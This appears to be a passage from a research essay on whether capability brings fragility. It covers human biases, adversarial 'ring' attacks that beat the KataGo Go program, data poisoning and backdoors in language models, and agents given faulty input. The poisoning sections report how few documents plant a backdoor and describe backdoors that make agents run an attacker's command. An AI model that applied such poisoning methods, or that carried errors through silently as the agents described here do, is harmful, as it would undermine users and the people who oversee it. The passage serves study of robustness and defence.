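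The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* lists other errors that are largely independent of intelligence, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it. Researchers find this independence when each participant sees only one version of a problem, and so gets no hint that consistency is being tested. Much of this research used university students, whose test scores cover a fairly narrow range, so it could have missed a modest relation between intelligence and these errors in the wider population.

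Myside bias is also an odd kind of fragility, because it often prevents good evidence and arguments from having any effect. A person who dismisses every unwelcome argument is hard to mislead toward conclusions they dislike, but equally hard to correct.

*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reports a result closer to the fragility claim. The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability to work with numbers, and then a table of results from an invented experiment. In one version, the experiment tested a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse; of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The correct conclusion is that the cream did harm, because only 75 per cent of its users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the other patients. Anyone who compares only 223 with 107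 would think the cream worked.

Numerate people did better on this problem. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a gun ban on crime, and their answers depended on their politics. Less numerate people were about 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their political side, and highly numerate people were about 45 points more likely. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill with numbers selectively, checking the figures more carefully when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

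The gap can widen even if numeracy does no harm. Suppose that less numerate people answer correctly 50 per cent of the time when the correct answer suits them and 25 per cent when it does not, while highly numerate people score 80 and 35 per cent. The gap grows from 25 to 45 points, yet the highly numerate do better in both cases. For numeracy to be harmful, highly numerate people would have to score lower than the less numerate on the same problem when its correct answer does not suit them. If both groups scored the same, numeracy would have made no difference on that problem.

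Even the wider gap may not be real. Persson and colleagues failed to reproduce it in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), as did Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023). Political bias itself is well established, so intelligence probably gives little protection against it. There is much less reason to think intelligence makes it worse.

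### Why evolution has not made people smarter

If high intelligence does so little harm, we might expect natural selection to have produced more of it. Yudkowsky starts from the same puzzle in his argument about simple enhancements and infers a hidden drawback. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse described one form such a drawback could take in *Cliff-Edged Fitness Functions and the Persistence of Schizophrenia* (2004). In this model, a trait becomes more useful as it increases, until it suddenly becomes disastrous. Racehorses are an example, since breeding for speed has given them long, light leg bones that break easily.

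Suppose each additional standard deviation of some trait gives people 3 per cent more surviving children, but anyone beyond a certain cutoff has none. If the amount of variation stays fixed, natural selection moves the average towards the cutoff until the gain for most people balances the loss among those beyond it. For a trait that follows a bell curve, this happens when the average is about 2.3 standard deviations below the cutoff, which leaves about 1 per cent of people beyond it. A serious disorder can therefore persist even though selection acts against everyone who has it. In the forest model of highly optimized tolerance, the worst losses come from unexpected fires, but here a steady loss occurs even when the average is at the level that produces the most surviving children.

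The model would support the fragility claim if the trait near the cliff edge were intelligence itself. Disorders would then be most common among the most intelligent people, but the population studies found the reverse. In the Norwegian data, each step up the ability scale was associated with 21 per cent lower odds of schizophrenia, the disorder in Nesse's title. The cliff could still involve a narrower trait that is only loosely related to intelligence.

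Hills and Hertwig (2011) describe milder limits in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* Some arise within a single task. A stimulant can help an inattentive person concentrate, but a larger dose, or the same dose in someone already attentive, can make performance worse. Others arise between tasks, when a change that helps with one hinders another. The psychologist Alexander Luria described a man who could remember long lists for years but struggled to follow the meaning of a simple passage, because every word called up a vivid image.

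These examples give good reason to doubt that more of any one mental quality is always better. They are weaker evidence about intelligence as a whole, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In Gale and colleagues' army data, the correlations between the verbal, logical, spatial and technical tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. If ability at one task usually came at the expense of another, many of these correlations should be negative.

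In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turn the puzzle into a test for proposed enhancements. Anyone who suggests one should explain why evolution has not already produced it. They accept three kinds of answer:

- Conditions have changed. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious cost when food was scarce but is a minor one where food is plentiful.
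- People want something that natural selection does not favour. A change that makes someone happier or better at mathematics may do nothing for the number of their descendants.
- Evolution could not get there. It works by small steps, each of which has to survive, so it cannot easily cross a stretch of worse designs to reach a better one. It may also have had too little time.

If none of these explanations applies to an enhancement, it probably has a hidden drawback. The test identifies enhancements against which the evolutionary objection is weak, though it cannot show that they are safe. Larger brains are one example, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis and caesarean births have loosened that limit.

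The limits set by energy, birth and evolution's small steps depend on biology, and a designed mind would face different ones. It would still need energy, but it could draw far more than the roughly 20 watts a human brain uses, and its designer could discard a whole plan and start again. The trade-offs that Hills and Hertwig describe are more general, because any mind with limited time has to choose between concentrating on one thing and watching for others, though a faster mind can do more of both.

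Nesse's model is partly biological. Machines can have sharp edges too, but in living things some individuals keep falling past the edge because parents cannot control the variation in the genes they pass on. A designer who could make exact copies could place them all just short of the edge and lose none. Because the copies would be equally exposed, however, a change in conditions that moved the edge slightly could disable them all at once.

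## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Researchers can make a program play thousands of games against the same opponent, although they cannot put thousands of people through the same hardship. Go suits this kind of test because the best programs are far stronger than any human professional. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

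Most of the research concerns KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when the attacks on it began.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network estimates the chance of winning and gives each legal move a probability of being the best. The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. At each of KataGo's turns in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

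V + αp√(N − 1)/(1 + n),

until it reaches a position it has not examined. V is the average estimated chance of winning among the positions already examined after that move, and p is the probability the network gave the move. N is the number of positions examined from that turn onwards, n is the number examined after the move, and α is a constant. The second term is large for promising moves that the search has barely explored, and it shrinks as n grows. At the opponent's turns, the search uses the same method to look for the moves that are worst for KataGo. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

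KataGo's strength therefore depends on how many positions it searches. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the network plays like a weak professional without search, and that KataGo surpasses the best human players when it searches about 128 positions per move.

KataGo learns by playing against itself, which ought to make it robust as well as strong. An idealised form of this training provably leads to play that no opponent can exploit. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons to expect robustness in Go. An attacker can only make legal moves, and the game has no built-in trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If programs are fragile even in Go, high average-case skill (how well a system does against the opponents it usually meets) does not guarantee worst-case skill (how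 well it does against the opponent it handles worst).

### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Its network had about 1 million parameters, compared with 47 million for KataGo's. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

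A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, but none when KataGo searched 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained another attacker against the corrected program.

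This attacker found a much more serious weakness. It won all 1,048 games against the corrected program playing without search, and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the ordinary version searching 4,096 positions per move.

Yet the attacker was a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about beginner level. As in rock-paper-scissors, the novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the novice.

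### The ring

The attacker first places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside, fills its remaining liberties and captures it. The ring is usually so large that losing it decides the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 per cent before the tenth move. The attacker started the small inner group at move 20 and spent more than 100 moves closing in on the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In most of the attacker's wins, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The researchers point out on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*,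 that by then the position could have been hopeless for many moves.

Wu has suggested that the network may judge whether a group is safe by passing information about liberties from stone to stone. In a ring, the information can return to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties several times. Wang and colleagues found some support for this by changing a stone or two to break the ring while keeping the state of the game almost the same. Many versions of the network then evaluated the position very differently, so the ring itself seems to cause the error.

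People can learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 out of 15 against the strongest program on the server, without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the ring against several rival programs. These were not copies of KataGo, so similar training can evidently produce the same weakness in separate programs.

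### What more search can do

The attacker's win rate fell to 82 per cent when KataGo searched 1 million positions per move, and to 72 per cent at 10 million, though Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each setting. This is evidence against the fragility claim, since more search made the same network both stronger and harder to exploit. But searching about 2,400 times as many positions reduced the attacker's win rate by only about a quarter, and at 10 million positions a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

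Some of the decline may have occurred because the attacker predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did no searching. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested ten fixed positions, each from the last point at which KataGo could have won a game it lost to an earlier attacker. KataGo chose a wrong move in all ten when it searched 1,600 positions, and a correct move in eight of them when it searched 500,000. But in five positions from games it lost to the fully trained attacker while searching 1 million positions per move, KataGo still chose a losing move after searching 1 billion.

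### Three attempts at a defence

Nobody had designed KataGo to resist such attacks, so Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of making it more robust.

In December 2022, KataGo's official training began to start 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions that contained the ring attack, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker stopped winning. But when Tseng and colleagues retrained it, using 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence, its win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent. The new attack differed only slightly from the old one. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. A rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it rarely worked against much deeper searches.

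Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024 the attackers that had used them hardly ever won, but another retrained attacker, which built larger rings, won 56 per cent of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Retraining this attacker took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, although training the earlier version it was built on had taken much more than the retraining did.

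Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then retrained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With a modest amount of search, each new KataGo usually beat every attacker from earlier rounds. A final attacker, trained against the last version, still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker that had not trained against the intermediate versions won 81 per cent at 512 positions, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, as the original version won 66 per cent of its games against the defended one at 4,096 positions.

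KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mainly combined information from neighbouring points, which might have explained its trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two out of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played it, still won 2.5 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. After retraining, the attacker won 78 per cent even when the program searched 65,536. In one position that Black was winning, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 per cent. When the researchers changed one stone to break a ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent.

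The table gives the cost of each attack, including any earlier training that the attacker inherited.

| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Original (2022) | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Practice with rings (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
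| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that the original attack took 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's training; the table gives 10 per cent because it uses a higher estimate for that training. The transformer is a special case because its training was short. Most of the computing power counted for its attacker went into the original attack, but the retraining alone took about 73 per cent as much as the transformer's training. That is still a large share, so this case shows that the weakness can survive a change of design, but not that exploiting it takes little computing power.

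A forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, asks whether KataGo has one or two faults that more training could remove, or so many that a new attacker will always find another. Tseng and colleagues' results fall between these two possibilities. Most of the effective attacks used some kind of ring, but KataGo did not learn a general defence against all of them. Whether KataGo counts as superhuman depends on whether the word refers to average-case or worst-case skill.

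KataGo's networks have changed since these tests. In May 2024, KataGo's developers announced a larger type of network on its training site, which they expected to be by far the strongest for a given amount of search. Tseng and colleagues did not attack it. By September 2026, according to KataGo's site, the official training used transformers. Given how the earlier transformer performed, switching to transformers probably did not remove the weakness by itself, but longer training and more practice with rings might have reduced it.

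### Whether weaker programs are harder to exploit

KataGo's losses show that a serious weakness can persist at a very high level of skill. To show that skill makes a program more fragile, researchers would also have to find that weaker programs are less exploitable.

One of Tseng and colleagues' results seems to support this. They saved versions of the transformer and of a small convolutional network at many stages of training and tested them against the original attacker. As the programs grew stronger, they lost to it more often.

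But that attacker had learned to exploit a strong version of KataGo, and its tricks may work only on programs that play similarly. When Wang and colleagues trained separate attackers against the 2022 version and a weaker one, each did better against the version it had trained against. A very weak program may also escape a trap by luck. Wang and colleagues suggest that one early version survived some attacks because, like a human beginner, it made many unnecessary defensive moves that happened to save its large groups.

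Other results suggest that weaker programs are easier to exploit. Wang and colleagues' attacker quickly learned to beat that early version but improved only gradually against stronger ones. In a test without search, a later version, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, lost every game to a program that played random legal moves, while the 2022 version lost no more than 45 per cent of its games to any of the simple programs. The rule against early passing prevented nearly all of these losses, so they are little evidence about rings. Tseng and colleagues also cite work on a network that is part convolutional and part transformer. It was stronger than a purely convolutional network of similar size and handled rings better, though it was still vulnerable to them.

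A fairer test would train a new attacker against each version of KataGo with the same amount of computing. Even then, the answer would depend on how fragility is measured. KataGo wins almost every game against human players and loses almost every game to the ring attacker, so the gap between its average and worst results is far larger than that of a beginner-level program, which already loses most of its games. But KataGo is also much harder to beat, because an opponent has to discover or learn a special method, while any competent player can beat the weak program with ordinary moves.

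## Corrupted training data in small and large language models

Unlike KataGo, which learns from games against itself, a language model learns from text that other people have written. Developers collect much of this text from the public web, where anyone can post, so an opponent can damage a model before it is finished by posting corrupted text. Researchers call this data poisoning. Models can also deteriorate when trained on their own output, but the experiments on model size mostly concern text that someone else has corrupted.

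Larger models could be either more or less vulnerable to corrupted training data than smaller ones. They usually train on more text, so a given amount of bad material makes up a smaller part of it. But they also learn more from each example, possibly including the bad ones.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 large language models (LLMs) from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Each model had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and normally received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents to the training data to try to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

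The backdoor worked in models of every size tested with 250 corrupted documents, but in none with 100. The corrupted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. Dividing this total by the number of training tokens gives their share of the training data.

| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
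| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1 per cent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of this length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, further training that adapts an existing model to a task. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Between 50 and 90 corrupted examples were enough for the backdoor to work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the fine-tuning set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

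### Smaller shares but not fewer documents

The largest model was about 22 times as easy to corrupt as the smallest when measured by the share of training data required, but about equally easy when measured by the number of documents. The number is the better guide to an attacker's effort, since writing and posting 250 documents takes the same work whichever model is trained on them. By that measure, the experiment gives no sign that larger models are more fragile.

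The share matters more if bad documents are spread evenly across the web. If the smallest model's training text contained 250 of them, the largest model's would contain about 5,400. To leave no more than 100, a filter would have to remove 60 per cent of the bad documents from the smallest model's text and 98 per cent from the largest model's. The larger model is then at greater risk because it is trained on more text, not because it is more capable. A small model trained on the same 260 billion tokens would probably face much the same risk.

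The experiment could have missed a modest effect of model size. Souly and colleagues tried only three numbers of corrupted documents, so they might not have noticed if the smallest model needed 240 and the largest 120. But a difference that large is unlikely, because the backdoors began to work after similar numbers of corrupted documents at every size. The larger models' additional clean text could also have hidden an effect of size by diluting the corrupted documents. But when the researchers halved or doubled the training text for the two smaller sizes, the results hardly changed, so dilution probably had little effect.

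### Learning speed

Larger models do learn faster in other experiments. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters had to see a passage about 64 times before it could reproduce much of it word for word, while a model with 3 billion needed about 32 exposures and one with 8 billion needed 16. In *Octen-WebGR* (2026), models learned to match search queries with web addresses. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw each pair twice ranked the right address first for 64.3 per cent of queries, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model needed 16 exposures to do about as well. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) estimates that a tenfold increase in size multiplies the rate of memorisation by between 2.5 and 6.8, depending on the kind of text.

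*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that models recall facts better as they grow from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. This is useful, but a model that can learn a rare fact from a few mentions can presumably learn a falsehood the same way. Learning speed is therefore one of the more plausible reasons why more capable models might be more fragile.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were harmful. Every model received the same amount of clean text, so dilution of the harmful examples could not hide an effect of model size. Larger models learned more quickly to comply with harmful requests and to express a political bias. They also seemed to learn a backdoor in computer code more quickly, but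 that result could easily have been due to chance.

Part of the difference may come from how Bowen and colleagues scored the answers. They gave a harmful answer a higher score if it was specific and convincing, so a larger model could score higher by writing better. They subtracted the score each model had before fine-tuning, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a model that refuses a request gets a low score however well it can write. They also suggest that fine-tuning may undo safety training more easily in larger models. Researchers could separate this effect from learning speed by teaching models a harmless behaviour in the same way and checking whether size matters as much.

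Google's Gemma 2 family was probably an exception, because its larger versions picked up less harmful behaviour than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this trend was real at 96 per cent for harmful requests and above 99.9 per cent for political bias. However, the smallest Gemma 2 model was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the larger ones may not have been unusually robust. The researchers mention distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, as a possible cause.

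Developers can also change how fast a model learns by adjusting the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the parameters. When Souly and colleagues cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of corrupted examples needed for the language-switching backdoor rose from 20 to 90. *TRAP* (2026) describes a comparison in which a 1-billion-parameter model memorised less than a 70-million-parameter one, but the larger model's learning rate was a tenth of the smaller one's. At equal rates, larger models generally memorised faster. A lower rate can therefore offset some of the effect of size, but it also slows useful learning.

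### Whether the bad lessons last

After learning from web text, a model usually gets more training before anyone uses it, and this can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that a language-switching backdoor slowly faded as they continued training on clean text. Training on examples of the opposite behaviour weakened backdoors much faster. About 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Learning from a few examples can therefore help correct a model as well as corrupt it. But Souly and colleagues did not put their models through realistic safety training, and the behaviours they tested, gibberish and a change of language, are very simple.

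Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more harmful backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command. They trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them corrupted, and then turned the models into agents using only clean data. They tested two kinds of trigger, the text that activates the backdoor.

| Parameters | Attack success rate, first trigger | Attack success rate, second trigger |
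|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, so they overstate the risk in a single attempt. If all the prompts were equally risky, an agent that ran the command in 8 per cent of attempts would score about 93 per cent. The rise with size is still steep, and it appeared in both cases.

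Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. This would fit Souly and colleagues' result, because they tested their gibberish backdoor before any such training. A larger model may need about as many documents as a smaller one to learn a simple backdoor, but keep it for longer. Souly and colleagues cite work by Evan Hubinger and others in which backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, although those researchers had added the backdoors by fine-tuning. The difference may also be partly due to competence, since a small model could fail to reproduce the attacker's command correctly.

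The attack also required far more than 250 documents. A share of 0.1 per cent was about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts with the second trigger, though this figure comes from a single training run. The number of documents needed to make a model produce gibberish may therefore be far too small to teach it a more complicated behaviour that has to survive later training.

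Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, the most capable ones available, to be at least as vulnerable. But these are orders of magnitude larger, and results from three model sizes between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters are a weak basis for predicting their behavior.

### General damage to a model

Bad data can also make a model worse at everything, without creating a hidden behaviour. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed the formula

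damage = C × ε^a,

where ε is the share of bad data and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training.

The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, although a simple argument implies that a should be 2. Fully trained parameters are at a minimum of the error. A small share ε of bad data moves them a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the error grows with the square of that distance. Halving the share of bad data would then cut the damage to a quarter.

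They therefore built a simplified model in which the learner must estimate many separate quantities and a few examples carry extreme values. The chance that a value exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extremes. The learner limits the influence of extreme examples by cutting them off at the best possible level. The result depends on how much clean data there is for each quantity:

- If clean data are scarce, one bad example can ruin the estimate of a quantity. The share of bad data determines how many estimates are ruined, and a is q/(q + 2).
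- If clean data are plentiful, they dilute the bad examples, which cause a small error in every estimate. In that case a is 2 − 2/q.

With q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 when clean data are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful. Cutting the share of bad data by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. For any q above about 1.24, small amounts of bad data do more harm when clean data are scarce.

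In this theory, a model that grows while its training data stay the same has less clean data for each quantity and may become more fragile. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, by contrast, adding parameters while the data stay fixed reduces the minimum sensitivity. The two results are compatible because the theory concerns bad training data, while the law concerns disturbed inputs to a trained model.

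In Halder and colleagues' experiments, both C and a were higher for larger models at the end of the planned training. A higher C increases the damage, but a higher a reduces it when ε is small. For example, if C is 1 and a is 0.8 for a small model, and C is 2 and a is 1 for a large one, the large model is damaged more when 10 per cent of the data are bad (0.20 against 0.16), but less when 1 per cent are (0.020 against 0.025). Which model is more fragile can therefore depend on how much of the data is bad. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their simplified model and real language models rests on assumptions that nobody has established.

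### Larger models and broader misbehaviour

The evidence from models closest to frontier size concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example causes misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and 12 openly available models on code with security flaws. GPT-4o, whose size they put at about 200 billion parameters, began to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Only two of the open models did so in both of their training runs, and they had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters.

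Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and this effect was 0.67. But with so few models, a few very large ones can strongly affect the correlation, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters that found a statistically insignificant trend in the opposite direction. Size also cannot be the whole explanation, because a version of the 671-billion-parameter model that had not been trained as an assistant showed the effect in only one of two runs. Models that behaved better at the start also tended to deteriorate more, perhaps partly because they had more room to get worse.

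Every code example in the harmful training set was flawed, so the models received far more corrupted data than in a poisoning attack, which uses only a few bad documents. Even so, the models usually learned to write flawed code before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid the wider misbehaviour by stopping training early, when the model had already learned at least 90 per cent of the narrow task.

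## AI agents given faulty, distracting or hostile input

Models can receive bad input after training as well as during it. AI agents receive a lot of it because they read emails, web pages, files and the output of other programs. Researchers can therefore test the fragility claim more directly on agents than on people or Go programs, using accidental faults, distracting text or instructions planted by an attacker.

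### Accidental faults

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long jobs in ordinary software, scored pass or fail. In each disturbed run, the researchers altered one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes carried over from earlier work, or the descriptions of the agent's tools. They removed information, added irrelevant information or made existing information wrong, which gives 12 kinds of fault and 300 disturbed runs per model on each benchmark.

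A separate language model checked that each altered task still had a solution. In one finance task, the notes lacked a figure needed to value a takeover, and the agent could succeed only by asking for it.

The table lists the models by their score on a general capability index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Each cell gives the clean score, the disturbed score and the relative loss.

| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
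|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 to 68.2 (15.8%) | 32.0 to 28.3 (11.6%) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 to 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 to 29.7 (12.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 to 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 to 23.0 (28.1%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 to 36.4 (43.1%) | 12.0 to 7.1 (40.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 to 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 to 24.1 (24.7%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 to 52.3 (27.4%) | 16.0 to 7.1 (55.6%) |
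| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 to 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 to 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 to 58.4 (14.1%) | 24.0 to 16.4 (31.7%) |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 to 54.1 (15.5%) | 16.0 to 8.3 (48.1%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 to 33.3 (40.5%) | 24.0 to 18.7 (22.1%) |

Every model did worse on both benchmarks. The average score fell by 21.8 per cent on APEX-Agents and 26.4 per cent on Toolathlon. The three most capable models lost an average of 8 per cent on APEX-Agents and 17 per cent on Toolathlon, while the other seven lost 27 and 35 per cent.

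Contrary to the fragility claim, the more capable of the ten models tended to be more robust, but the trend is too weak to rule out chance. The rank correlation between capability and robustness is about 0.3 on one benchmark and 0.4 on the other, and with only ten models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. The study found no sign that capable models are less robust, and it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for them.

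Models also differ a great deal for reasons unrelated to general capability. The two DeepSeek models are one point apart on the index, yet one lost 4.4 per cent on APEX-Agents and the other 46.6 per cent. Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss on that benchmark, but its clean score was so low that it still finished eighth of the ten under disturbance. Some of this variation is probably luck, because with so few tasks, a lucky clean run raises both a model's clean score and its apparent loss.

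The most harmful kind of fault depended on the work. Altered procedures and redundant information hurt agents most on APEX-Agents, while gaps in the user's request hurt them most on Toolathlon. The ten models' rankings on the two benchmarks were also almost unrelated, so a model that handles faults well in one job may handle them badly in another.

Xu and colleagues then read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded with clean input and failed with faulty input. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong. The most common mistake, made in 13 runs, was accepting a wrong value and carrying it through to the final answer. The agent clearly stated a problem in only one run, and it gave up without asking the user or checking the source.

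Small faults can do more harm than large ones because they can be harder to notice. Hunyuan-3-High's success rate fell by 21 points when researchers rewrote the description of one of its tools, but by about 5 points when they removed a tool or added a fake one. A missing tool produces an error message, whereas a tool with a false description still runs. These results suggest that an agent's ability to notice a fault matters as much as its ability to work around one, though each comparison rests on only about 20 tasks.

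### Misleading text

Input can also be accurate and complete but surrounded by irrelevant text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called NoisyBench from 11 existing question sets covering mathematics, science, document search, social bias and customer service. They added a random document, an unrelated conversation, or a misleading passage that resembled the question but did not help answer it. For most models, the misleading passages lowered scores the most.

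| Model | Clean score | Score with misleading text | Relative loss | Relative loss using ordinary averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 48.0 | 38.3% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 34.2% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 50.2 | 30.3% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 45.6 | 35.4% | 26% |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 40.5% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 32.7 | 43.9% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 6.3 | 80.6% | 45% |

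The last column is needed because Lee and colleagues combined the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest score. The harmonic mean of 50 and 1 is about 2, while their ordinary average is 25.5. On one customer-service test, the 8-billion-parameter model in the last row scored 10.2 with clean input and 0.8 with misleading text, which accounts for much of its 80.6 per cent loss. With ordinary averages, it still has the largest loss, but by a far smaller margin.

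Taken alone, the first four rows could support the fragility claim, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest clean score and lost the largest share of it. With misleading text, it still had the second-highest score of the four, above Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had lost a smaller share. Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore more fragile than Flash by relative loss, but the better choice of the two for work with messy input.

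Each of the three weaker models lost more than any of the four stronger ones, whichever average is used. This is clearer evidence against the fragility claim than the AgentPerturb results, although it covers only seven models, all from 2025 or earlier.

One of Lee and colleagues' experiments supports a limited form of the claim. They gave the models tools, such as a search function and a calculator, and had them work in several planned steps. This improved scores on clean input, but when the input contained distracting text, the models did worse than they had without the tools. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents trust whatever a tool returns, and that a false lead picked up early influences every later step. An addition that improves a system's performance under normal conditions can therefore make it perform worse under disturbance than it would have without the addition.

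Training can reduce this weakness. Lee and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers and for picking out the useful part of a cluttered input, which raised its score with misleading text from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding correct answers alone raised the score to 31.5, while training the model to imitate good answers lowered it to 16.7.

### Why longer reasoning can make distraction worse

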